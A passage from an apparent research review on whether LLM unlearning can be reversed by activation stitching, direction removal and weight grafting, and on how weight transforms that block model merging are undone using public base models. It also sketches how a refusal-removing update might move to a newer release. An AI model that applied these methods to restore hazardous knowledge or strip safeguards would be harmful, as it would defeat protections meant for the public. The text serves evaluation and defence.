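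MMLU served as the control. If stitching simply made the models better at multiple-choice tests, their general knowledge scores should have risen too. Those scores barely changed for all three models, apart from a slight improvement with ELM, so the recovery was specific to the unlearned subject.

Comparing the weights makes the RMU result less surprising. A stitch at layer 6 gives the hybrid the original's first six layers, but the first five were already identical in both models, so the graft restores only one layer. Sharma and Trivedi also restored each edited layer separately, which raised accuracy to between 47% and 63%. Putting one RMU layer into the original model did no damage, and accuracy fell to 30% only when all three were put in. The three layers evidently produce the forgetting together, probably because training fitted each one to the others. SimNPO's change was spread more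 widely across layers. Restoring the best single layer raised accuracy to 55%, and full recovery required restoring about eight.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a reason why RMU is so easy to reverse. Activations vary strongly along a few main directions and weakly along many others. RMU's training signal acts mostly along the main directions, where changes are easy to undo. The paper proposes a variant that applies the signal only along the weak directions.

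All of these scores come from the probabilities the models gave to the four answer letters. A model can pick the right letter and still be unable to explain anything. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found that RMU models write gibberish when they detect hazardous content, and that some attacks restored the hazardous knowledge but not the ability to hold a conversation. Sharma and Trivedi deliberately produced no hazardous text, so their results don't show whether the stitched models could give usable help.

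### Did the unlearned model keep the knowledge?

Recovery alone cannot show that the unlearned model still had the knowledge, because we would expect recovery to succeed whether unlearning hid the knowledge or destroyed it. For example, if a method set all the weights in the edited layers to zero, whatever those layers had stored would be gone, yet copying them back from the original model would restore every answer.

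RMU and ELM edit only three or four layers, so any knowledge stored in the rest of the network must still be there. It is still uncertain how much knowledge the edited layers held, and whether the model can use the remaining knowledge without weights grafted from the original model.

Sharma and Trivedi ran several tests to distinguish between the two explanations. In one, they gave the original model each question with its answer options shuffled, so that the correct answer had a different letter, and stitched the resulting activations into the unlearned model. The unlearned model chose the letter that was correct in the shuffled version 61% to 64% of the time, and the one that was correct in the unshuffled version only 11% to 13% of the time. They conclude that the answer comes from the original model's activations.

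The test confirms that the donor supplies the question, but it cannot distinguish a donor that supplies a finished answer from one that supplies a well-processed question to upper layers that still hold the knowledge needed to answer it. Stitching at every token discards everything the unlearned model computed below the join, including its processing of the options. The upper layers receive only the shuffled question, so they could not have answered the version given to the unlearned model. A hybrid that answers the question it receives would give the same figures. If it is right 61% of the time, its remaining answers are spread over three wrong letters, at about 13% each.

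A second test stitched only the last one or five tokens and let the unlearned model process the rest of the question. Accuracy stayed at the unlearned level for RMU and ELM, but for SimNPO it rose from 46.0% to 52.1% with five tokens. So at these early layers, the end of the donor's prompt does not yet contain a finished answer that the later layers could use. The donor's contribution seems to be spread across the question, though the correct option might already be marked somewhere earlier in the text.

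The most useful tests add no question-specific information from the original model. Sharma and Trivedi subtracted the unlearned model's average activation on MMLU questions from its average on WMDP biology questions, then removed this one direction from the model's activations. This test doesn't use the original model. In a related test, they added the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations. This vector is computed using the original model, but it is the same for every question, so it contains no information about which option is correct for a particular question. The table shows accuracy on 891 held-out questions.

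| Unlearned version | Unchanged (%) | Own direction removed (%) | Average difference from the original added (%) | Random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 31.0 | 48.9 | 55.2 | 31.2 |
| ELM | 24.1 | 39.4 | not reported | 22.7 |
| SimNPO | 44.7 | not reported | 59.8 | 44.9 |

Removing the unlearned model's own direction, without using the original model, closed about half of the gap to the original's 65.0% for RMU and a little over a third for ELM. Random vectors had no effect, and MMLU scores hardly changed. It makes sense that this works on RMU, because RMU pushes all hazardous text towards the same target, which leaves a shift that shows up in an average.

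Adding the average difference closed about 70% of the gap for RMU and nearly three-quarters for SimNPO. Some of SimNPO's gain may come from repair of the model's general abilities, because its MMLU score also rose, from 48.9% to 54.9%.

These fractions are minimums because each test changes only one direction at one layer. Knowledge that a test fails to recover may be gone, or a better method might recover it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* had already recovered 64.7% accuracy from an RMU model by removing directions from its activations, compared with 64.4% for the original model. That suggests RMU deletes very little. ELM may delete more, since accuracy rose only from 29.7% to 42.2% when Gandikota and colleagues retrained their ELM model on the forget text.

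Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found the same pattern with invented facts. They taught models about fictitious authors in five languages, trained them to forget some of the authors, and then steered the models' activations along a single direction, computed by comparing the models before and after unlearning. This recovered 50% of the forgotten knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. Their main unlearning method trained the models to say they did not know, much like refusal training, so it may be easier to reverse than methods that target the knowledge more directly.

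Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, have given mixed results. *The WMDP Benchmark* reported that probes did little better than chance on models unlearned with CUT, and took this as evidence that the method did more than hide the knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi also found little when a probe had to name the correct letter. It scored 33% for RMU and 32% for ELM, where chance is 25%. But a probe that judged each option separately reached 48% for RMU and 51% for ELM, against 63% for the original model. If that score counts how often the probe ranked the right option first, chance is also 25%, and the activations still contained a good deal of information about the answers. But a probe can pick up clues in the wording of the options, so this is weaker evidence than recovering the model's own answers.

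### What transplants reveal about storage

A transplant in the opposite direction avoids the ambiguity. If the receiving model never learned a fact but can state it after receiving some of the donor's weights, the fact must have come from those weights. Two studies have used this approach on facts that models learned during fine-tuning.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, fine-tuned four language models on made-up facts, such as which actors starred together in nonexistent films. They then ran the pretrained model with fine-tuned weights swapped in for particular tokens and components. They argue that activation patching cannot locate a mechanism cleanly because it overwrites everything earlier layers added to the residual stream. Swapping in a weight matrix leaves the stream intact and changes the computation performed on it.

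Researchers found two routes to a learned fact, which they call enrichment and recall. In enrichment, the model adds information about a person while it reads the name. In recall, it retrieves the fact at the last token, just before answering. Using fine-tuned weights at only the name and the last token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. In some cases, one route alone was enough. Recall depended partly on MLPs in the final layers.

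This redundancy makes unlearning difficult because a method that blocks one route can make a model fail a test while leaving the other route intact. Nief and colleagues did not study unlearned models, but their result may help explain why edits to a few early layers hide much more knowledge than they delete.

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) used a similar transplant to decide which parts of a model unlearning should change. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles both images and text, on profiles of individual people. They then copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one and measured how much more probable the correct answers became. Copying only the MLP weights produced about 80% of the gain from copying both MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights produced 58%.

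The two figures add up to well over 100%, so they are not shares of a fixed stock of knowledge. Either set of weights can supply some of the same knowledge, as we would expect given the two routes. The gain is measured in log-probability, so 80% of the gain does not mean 80% of the facts. With those limits, the experiment shows that MLP weights can transfer much of the knowledge to a model that lacked it. This is compatible with the findings of Hong and colleagues, since unlearning can disrupt retrieval of the knowledge while leaving it in the MLPs.

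The largest gains per layer came from layers 9 to 16, counting from one. RMU and ELM edit Zephyr just below that range. If hazardous knowledge were distributed similarly, most of it would lie in layers that RMU and ELM do not edit. This comparison is only suggestive, because LLaVA is a different model and facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be stored differently from facts learned in pretraining.

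Ko and colleagues used the result to build an unlearning method that trains only selected MLP layers. In Qwen2.5-VL, another image-and-text model, the method reduced accuracy on questions about the people to be forgotten from 84% to 36%. It still works by making the correct answers less probable, so training the layers that store a fact does not guarantee that the fact is gone.

### When the original model is available

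A developer always has the checkpoint from before unlearning, so it can run all of these tests before release. Stitching requires no training, and a sweep through the layers shows how narrow the edit is. If restoring a single layer brings back all the unlearned knowledge, as it did with RMU, the unlearning depends on a fragile combination of changes. Sharma and Trivedi hope developers will use the sweep to check whether training has worked.

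Even if weights from the original model fully restore the unlearned knowledge, that alone should not count as a failure of unlearning, because the same could happen with a model that had truly forgotten. Tests that add no knowledge from outside the unlearned model are stricter. If removing a direction computed from that model restores half of the lost accuracy, the knowledge was still in the model, and someone without a donor model might recover it.

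Sharma and Trivedi argue that an unlearned model remains unreliable unless it can block the use of forbidden knowledge supplied through its activations. This requirement is reasonable if attackers can obtain a donor model that has the knowledge. Otherwise, it guards against an attack that nobody outside the company could carry out.

The attack was pointless in the published experiments because anyone can download the donor model, the original Zephyr. It answers the hazardous questions about as well as any of the stitched models and has no unlearning to remove. Replacing all the edited layers of the RMU version would reproduce the original.

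Grafting is a practical threat when the donor has the hazardous knowledge but the protected model is better in other ways. A developer might publish a base model, train it into a much more capable assistant, and apply unlearning only to the assistant. The merging experiments on WMDP showed that instruction-tuned models know about as much hazardous material as their base models, so the public base could act as the donor. An older release without unlearning could also act as the donor for a newer, protected one. Nobody has published a test of either case. Sharma and Trivedi used each model's immediate predecessor as the donor, and it is unclear how well layers from a less closely related model would work.

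Withholding the checkpoint from just before unlearning is therefore not enough if an earlier model from the same family, with the same knowledge, is already public. The developer would have to remove the knowledge before publishing any model in the family, or filter it out of the pretraining data so that none of the models learn it.

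## Moving weight updates between model versions

In the unlearning experiments, each donor was the protected model's immediate predecessor, but an attacker may have only an older release from the same family or a separately pretrained model of the same design. Research on reusing fine-tuning across versions shows how much two models can differ before their weights can no longer be combined. Most of this work was meant to spare developers from repeating post-training (everything after pretraining) for each new release.

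### Why siblings usually line up

A network with one input, x, and two hidden units is enough to show why weights from separately trained networks don't combine well. Each unit multiplies x by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. Networks A and B contain the same two units in opposite order.

| Network | Incoming weight, unit 1 | Incoming weight, unit 2 | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
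|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B both compute the absolute value of x, but their average returns zero for every input. Swapping B's units before averaging would make B identical to A, so the average would also compute the absolute value.

Now suppose a little fine-tuning changes A's weights to 1.2 and −0.8. For inputs of 3 and −3, the fine-tuned model outputs 3.6 and 2.4. Averaging its weights with A's gives a model that outputs 3.3 and 2.7, halfway between the two models' outputs. Unit 1 handles positive inputs in both models and unit 2 handles negative ones, so the average combines units that do the same job.

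Real models that share a base model also inherit its arrangement of units, and Song and Zheng report that fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their pretrained values.

Crisostomi describes an experiment by Frankle and colleagues that tested how much training two models must share to remain compatible. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting point but showed them the data in different orders. Copies of standard vision models remained compatible if they split after a certain point early in training. Two models may therefore be compatible even if they separated long before the end of pretraining, although large language models could behave differently.

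### Measuring linear connectivity

Two checkpoints are linearly connected if the models on the straight line between them perform about as well as the two ends. To test this, researchers build a series of mixtures and measure the loss of each, meaning its error on a chosen task. Crisostomi defines the loss barrier as the worst loss along the line minus the average loss of the two ends:

barrier = max over λ of L((1−λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

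Here L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1. A barrier near zero means that no mixture has a noticeably higher loss than the average of the two original networks' losses. In the example above, if the loss is the squared error at x = 3, both networks have a loss of 0 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 9, so the barrier is 9. Swapping B's units before mixing reduces the barrier to 0.

The barrier depends on the task used to measure the loss. The merges of Gemma with its base model preserved mathematical ability but lowered the toxicity score by a third or more, so a path with no barrier for one ability may still have one for a safeguard.

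### From one Llama release to the next

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025), Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 3.0 8B base model from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 10.7 points without any training. They also did the reverse, transferring the difference from 3.1 to 3.0. The table gives percentages. MATH is a set of competition math problems.

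| Model | GPQA | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 21.9 | 19.3 | 56.6 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base plus the 3.0 update | 32.6 | 29.9 | 79.8 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 31.5 | 28.8 | 81.1 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 22.3 | 17.3 | 55.6 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base plus the 3.1 update | 25.9 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 31.3 | 50.3 | 86.5 | 80.5 |

The first transfer slightly outperformed Llama 3.1 Instruct on GPQA but scored 20 points lower on MATH. Someone who already had Llama 3.0 Instruct, the model that supplied the update, would have gained little from the transfer. The result was within 1.3 points of that model on five of the six tests that Lin and colleagues ran, and only instruction following (IFEval) improved clearly. The newer base model added little on these tests because it scored almost the same as the older one.

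The reverse transfer raised the older base model's MATH score from 17.3% to 44.7%. Most of Llama 3.1 Instruct's improvement in mathematics therefore came from the update rather than the newer base.

The method also works on a larger model. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) made the same transfer from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters, and the resulting model reached about 95% of the official instruction-tuned model's average performance.

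In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, then added each update to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which had already been through post-training. The scores are percentages on a translated test of general knowledge.

| Language | Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.1 Instruct plus the update |
|---|---|---|---|
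| Turkish | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Malagasy | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

In Turkish, the grafted model matched the donor, and in Malagasy it slightly outperformed both the donor and the newer model. In Sinhala, the newer model was already better than the donor, and the update lowered its score by less than a point.

### When transfer fails

To find the limits of transferring updates, Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B as if they were separate releases. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from general pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into the next stage, which used better web text and more technical material. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each update to the other four checkpoints. The table shows accuracy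 on GSM8K.

| Update taken from | Added to 1 | Added to 2 | Added to 3 | Added to 4 | Added to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Checkpoint 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Checkpoint 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
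| Own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Transfer between checkpoints 4 and 5 worked about as well as direct fine-tuning. Transfer among the first three checkpoints helped, but every result was at least 20 points below direct fine-tuning. Updates from checkpoints 1 and 2 badly damaged the two latest checkpoints, with checkpoint 5's score falling from 65.5% to as low as 17.3%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from a transferred update and that transfer works best when both checkpoints are in the same linearly connected region. The experiment can't fully separate these two effects, because the two strongest checkpoints are also only 6,000 steps apart. The researchers also inferred linear connectivity from the success of the transfers and did not report the loss along the lines between checkpoints.

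Connectivity cannot fully explain these results, because the barrier between two checkpoints is the same in both directions but the effects of transfer differed. Checkpoint 3's update raised checkpoint 4's score by 4.1 points, while checkpoint 4's update lowered checkpoint 3's by 1.8. A stronger model's update may depend on abilities that the weaker model lacks.

A different order of hidden units probably doesn't explain the failures either, since all five checkpoints come from one pretraining run. More likely, later pretraining changed the weights around the update, so the update no longer had the same effect.

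Another of their results doesn't fit the division into early and late checkpoints. Adding the complete post-training update from the finished OLMo 2 7B to checkpoint 3 raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.4% to 40.2% and the IFEval score from 15.7% to 68.3%. The same update gave the finished base model an equal IFEval gain of 52.6 points. Checkpoint 3 therefore benefited from a broad update from a later model, even though the narrow mathematics updates from checkpoints 4 and 5 had not helped it. An update's content seems to matter as well as its source. But the complete update lowered one checkpoint's MMLU score from 25.0%, which is no better than chance, to 1.4%.

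### Re-aligning updates between separately pretrained models

If two models come from separate pretraining runs, their hidden units are probably in different orders, and adding an update directly changes the wrong ones. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, try to fix this by reordering the update. Their method, TransFusion, looks for the arrangement of the older model's units that best matches the newer model's weights. It then rearranges the task vector in the same way before adding it:

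θ' = θ_new + απ(τ)

Here π is the reordering, τ is the task vector from the older model, and α scales that vector. The method needs no training or data.

Transformers make the matching harder because each attention layer contains several heads. Reordering all the units together could mix units from different heads and change what the model computes. TransFusion therefore first pairs whole heads by comparing their singular values, which are properties of a matrix that don't change when its rows or columns are reordered. It then matches units within each pair of heads. Each layer's output must also be in the same order as the residual stream it is added to.

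Rinaldi and colleagues tested the method on two CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The first column of figures gives the newer model's percentage accuracy without an update, and the others give the change in percentage points. Git Re-Basin is an earlier matching method that was not designed for transformers.

| Task | No update | Plain addition | Git Re-Basin | TransFusion |
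|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.02 | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
| Textures | 47.50 | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |
| Traffic signs | 43.42 | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| House numbers | 45.97 | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |

Re-alignment turned a loss into a gain on every task, but the gains were small. On satellite images, the gain was five points, about a tenth of what the newer model needed to match the fine-tuned older model, which scored above 95%. Using ten labelled images per class to tune the strength of the update in each layer raised that gain to 10 points. On four text tasks, the gains were between 2.5 and 6.5 points.

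Both models were also the same size, and far smaller than current language models. Reordering can help only if the two models have similar units in different places. Separately pretrained models may distribute functions across their units differently, in which case no reordering will make them match.

Later methods relax the architectural limit. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses rotations instead of reorderings to move updates between models of different widths. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than earlier transfer methods across models that differ in width, depth and pretraining. But those earlier methods are a weak baseline. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) describes a large gap between a transported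 update and real fine-tuning, and only partly closes it with a handful of examples from the new task. A shared pretraining run still makes transfer much more effective, but it is no longer necessary.

### Does long post-training make grafts harder?

Models fine-tuned from the same base are compatible partly because their weights have changed so little, so we might expect longer training to make them less compatible. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues report an example in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025). Hoping to recover forgotten knowledge, they merged three post-trained models with their starting checkpoints. Two of the models had started from Qwen2.5 Instruct, which was already post-trained, and the third from a base model.

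The table compares each merge with the post-trained model. "Lost" is the percentage of all questions that the post-trained model answered correctly and the merge did not, and "gained" is the reverse. Both figures are corrected for lucky guesses. The coding model was tested on a wider set of questions than the other two.

| Post-trained model | Share of the starting checkpoint | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
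| OpenThinker-7B | 20% | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 80% | 6.6 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20% | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80% | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 20% | 33.1 | 1.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 80% | 28.0 | 4.0 |

OpenThinker3 lost about half of its knowledge when it was merged with 20% of the starting checkpoint. The merged model often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. A merge with 80% of the starting checkpoint also did far worse than that checkpoint alone, losing correct answers on 26.0% of the questions and gaining them on 2.2%. The two models are not linearly connected, since each works on its own but mixtures close to either one fail.

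The coding model's gains and losses nearly cancelled out overall, but its mathematics performance got worse. With a 20% share, it lost 17.1% of the mathematics questions and gained 7.7%. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly with both mixtures.

Harmon and colleagues suggest that the weights had drifted further apart than in most merging research, but they did not measure this. Their explanation is plausible because *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) measured the gap between reasoning models and their direct-answer counterparts and found it much larger than in an earlier successful merge. The paper warns that merging methods that rely on linear connectivity can't be assumed to work on such pairs.

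Controlled experiments show a milder effect. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) fine-tuned vision and language models for between 2 and 2,048 steps, then merged models trained for the same number of steps. With most merging methods, performance eventually fell with longer training, but with plain averaging, accuracy stayed at its peak of 65.2% from 1,024 to 2,048 steps. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured loss barriers between language models fine-tuned with LoRA. The barriers grew with training but stayed below 0.35 even in heavily overfitted models. The paper attributes this to LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, so full fine-tuning may not keep the barriers as low.

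Other evidence shows that extensive training does not always make weights incompatible. The layer hybrids of Lasbordes and colleagues worked even though each of the two models had gone through about ten billion tokens of reasoning training. Lin and colleagues also moved the complete weight update of Tülu 3.1, which had gone through several stages of post-training including reinforcement learning, from Llama 3.1 to the Llama 3.0 base. GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.6% to 85.8%, close to the 89.9% of Tülu 3.1 itself. The amount of training only roughly indicates how far weights have drifted, because different kinds of training change them by very different amounts.

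Long post-training can therefore make some grafts harder, but developers can't rely on it because any protection would apply mainly to grafts from the distant starting checkpoint. A donor fine-tuned briefly from the finished model would still be close to it, however far both had moved from the base. Developers who want incompatible weights can instead transform them deliberately, for example by reordering the hidden units, as the next section describes.

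### From useful skills to safeguards

These experiments moved useful skills, but few measured safety. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Rinaldi and colleagues tested it. Harmon and colleagues included a Safety/Truth category, but its multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics and law don't show whether a model refuses harmful requests.

*Chat Vector* (2023) took the weight update that turns Llama 2 into a chat model and added it to versions of Llama 2 trained further on other languages. It then measured the toxicity of their answers to Chinese prompts. The aim was to carry alignment into a new language, not to remove it.

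*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) tested safety directly, though it used a single direction in the model's activations instead of a full task vector. It extracted a safety direction from each of two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and used each direction to edit the other model's weights. Safety scores improved in both, and the smaller model gained more from the larger model's direction than from its own. This is surprising because models of different sizes have no obvious reason to share coordinates. The two models may have more in common than their sizes suggest, or this kind of edit may not need a precise direction.

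The language experiment suggests how removing a safeguard might work across versions. If somebody fine-tuned an older release to comply with harmful requests, the difference between its weights and those of the original release would be an update of the same form as the Turkish one. If this update transferred as well as the Turkish one did, adding it to a newer safeguarded release would combine the newer model's abilities with the fine-tuned model's compliance. That would be a real gain over the donor, unlike most of the gains in the Llama 3.0 and 3.1 experiment.

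Two results suggest that compliance would transfer. Instruction following, which is also a broad habit, moved to an earlier OLMo checkpoint at full strength, and the harm vector of Hazra and colleagues changed refusals in sibling models. But an update fitted to the old safeguard might have little effect if the newer release refuses for different reasons or has much stronger refusal training. None of these experiments tested an update that removes refusals.

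Such a transfer would matter most just after a release, before anyone has trained an unprotected version of the new model, and for models too large for most people to fine-tune. Before release, the developer can test for it by adding weight updates from public unprotected versions of the previous model to the new one, then measuring refusals and ability. This test is most important when the new model is trained starting from the old one's weights. Pretraining from scratch would probably keep the old updates from working when simply added, but it would be very expensive, and attackers could still fine-tune the new model directly.

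## Transforming weights so that a model cannot be merged

A developer can make a finished model hard to merge with other models built on the same base by transforming its weights. The transformed model computes the same function, but its weights no longer correspond to those of the other models. Three defences, PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier, work this way. Each ruins an ordinary merge, but someone who compares the transformed weights with the public base model can undo most of the protection.

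### Why the function survives and the average does not

In an attention layer, each token produces a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. The layer compares one token's query with another token's key to decide how much information to move between them. If x and y are the two tokens' vectors, the comparison is

score = (x W_Q)(y W_K)ᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ affects the score. The developer can therefore choose any invertible matrix A and publish W_Q A in place of W_Q, and A⁻¹W_Kᵀ in place of W_Kᵀ:

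(W_Q A)(A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The matrix and its inverse cancel, so every score stays the same, but averaging the weights with a sibling's prevents this cancellation. In the example below, the protected model and its sibling start with identical weights, and the developer transforms the protected model with A = [0, 2; ½, 0], which is its own inverse. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

| Model | Query weights | Key weights (transposed) | Product |
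|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | [1, 0; 0, 1] | [1, 0; 0, 1] | [1, 0; 0, 1] |
| Protected model, transformed | [0, 2; ½, 0] | [0, 2; ½, 0] | [1, 0; 0, 1] |
| Average of the two | [½, 1; ¼, ½] | [½, 1; ¼, ½] | [½, 1; ¼, ½] |

In both original models, the first feature of a query responds only to the first feature of a key, and the second only to the second. In the average, the second column is twice the first, so every query responds to a key's second feature twice as strongly as to its first. The merged layer can no longer respond to one feature without also responding to the other. A real model would have errors like this in every head of every layer.

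The same cancellation works for the other two attention matrices, which determine what information moves. In an MLP, a nonlinear step between the two matrices prevents a general matrix from cancelling, so the developer can do little more than reorder the hidden units.

### PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier

In *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025), Wei, Yu and Sakuma introduced PaRaMS, which reorders the units of each MLP to put its weights as far as possible from those of the base model, and rescales the attention weights by random factors. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 to recognise emotions in text and merged it with a version trained on general instructions. The merged model classified 97.6% of the texts correctly without the defence and 21.4% with it. When they merged small add-on updates instead of full models, they could apply only the rescaling, and accuracy fell less, from 96.1%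 to 52.7%.

*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MergeLock, which transforms only the attention weights but uses a wider range of matrices than PaRaMS to mix, reorder and stretch them. In an image model, the query and key weights were an average distance of 0.3 from the base model after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.1 after PaRaMS and 270.3 after MergeLock. The developer can keep the matrices secret and share them only with approved users, who can then restore the original weights and merge the model as usual.

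*Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposed MergeBarrier. It rotates the query and key weights and replaces the nonlinear step in each MLP with a polynomial approximation, whose coefficients absorb the original weights. The transformed model computes nearly, but not exactly, the same function as the original. A mathematics model's GSM8K score fell from 58.8% to 57.9%, while an instruction-following model and a coding model lost less than a tenth of a point on their own tests. Merging the mathematics and instruction-following models, both built on Llama 2 13B, gave a GSM8K score of 62.2% without the defence and zero with it.

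All three teams wanted to protect developers' property. Wei and colleagues describe a "free-rider" who merges a company's published model into another, ignoring the licence and paying none of the training cost. Li and colleagues focus on models whose licences forbid commercial use. Wang and colleagues also mention that an attacker might merge in a harmful model to compromise safety, but none of the teams measured refusals.

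### What the public base model reveals

Let P be the secret transformation and τ the change made by fine-tuning. The published weights are then

(W_base + τ)P = W_base P + τP

*On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the second term is typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the first, in both image and language models. The published matrix is therefore almost exactly a rearranged copy of a matrix that anyone can download. If fine-tuning changed a hidden unit's weights by 1%, the unit still resembles its counterpart in the base model far more than it resembles any other unit, wherever the developer moved it.

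A more drastic transformation doesn't solve this problem. MergeLock moves the attention weights about 900 times as far from the base model as fine-tuning did, which explains why ordinary merges fail so badly. But moving the weights further doesn't necessarily make the transformation harder to reverse.

Wei and colleagues already knew that PaRaMS had this weakness. They tested merges between an image model trained to read house numbers and models trained for other tasks. Merged accuracy was 84.1% without a defence and 7.1% with PaRaMS, but an attacker who knew about the defence and had access to the base model restored it to 80.3%. Setting a random tenth of the protected model's weights to zero limited the attacker to 64.4%, but also reduced the protected model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%. Li and colleagues also used the base model to undo PaRaMS before merging. On average, their merges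 were about 98.5% as accurate as undefended ones.

MergeLock seemed stronger, because Wang and colleagues usually recovered only a few points of accuracy when they tried to realign its weights with a sibling model's. But they allowed only rotations, and MergeLock's matrices also stretch the weights, so their method could not have fully reversed the transformation.

Guo and colleagues built a recovery method that works against all three defences. For their main test, they fine-tuned CLIP, the image-and-text model, separately on eight image tasks. They protected one of the resulting models, merged all eight, and measured accuracy on the protected model's task. They repeated this for each model and averaged the results. The table also includes a larger CLIP model, GPT-2 on tests of language understanding, and Qwen2-7B on instruction following, mathematics and code. Each cell gives the score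 with the defence, then the score after recovery, both as percentages.

| Defence | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP | GPT-2 | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 84.6 | 68.8 | 49.1 |
| PaRaMS | 5.5 / 66.4 | 6.1 / 82.7 | 51.4 / 67.2 | 3.1 / 48.9 |
| MergeLock | 5.1 / 66.4 | 4.3 / 82.7 | 54.8 / 67.4 | 2.3 / 49.0 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3 / 60.8 | 7.0 / 80.1 | 50.7 / 59.9 | 15.8 / 47.1 |

Merges defended with PaRaMS or MergeLock recovered to within two points of the undefended merge in every case. GPT-2's scores never fell near zero because most of its tests are yes-or-no questions, so guessing gets about half of them right. The random zeros that had helped Wei and colleagues made little difference here, and the smaller CLIP merge still recovered to 65.0%. Combining all three defences protected no better than MergeBarrier alone, with recovery to 60.7%.

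The attacker doesn't need to know which models are protected. Guo and colleagues applied their method to every model before merging, and the average accuracy of unprotected models stayed at 88.8%.

MergeBarrier held up best, but not for the reason Li and colleagues gave. They argue that recovering the exact MLP weights from the polynomial is computationally infeasible, because the approximation error turns it into a problem known to be hard. Guo and colleagues used the base model's MLP layers instead of trying to recover those weights. This lost whatever fine-tuning had changed in those layers, but on Qwen2-7B their merges still came within about two points of the undefended merge.

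Researchers have found the same problem in software that hides model weights on users' devices. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) points out that scaling and reordering weights preserves their similarity to public pretrained weights, and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) exploits public pretrained weights in a similar way.

### What the error bound guarantees

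Guo and colleagues also prove that the error in the recovered attention weights cannot exceed the size of the fine-tuning change:

‖W_recovered − W_tuned‖ ≤ ‖τ‖

Here W_tuned is the fine-tuned matrix before the developer transformed it, and the double bars denote a matrix's overall size. Since τ is tiny compared with the weights, they present the bound as a guarantee that the attack will succeed.

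The bound guarantees much less than that. Suppose somebody ignored the protected model altogether and returned the plain base weights. The error would be

‖W_base − W_tuned‖ = ‖τ‖

which also satisfies the bound. But τ contains everything that fine-tuning added to these weights. An error as large as τ is small compared with the whole matrix and still large enough to lose the entire change.

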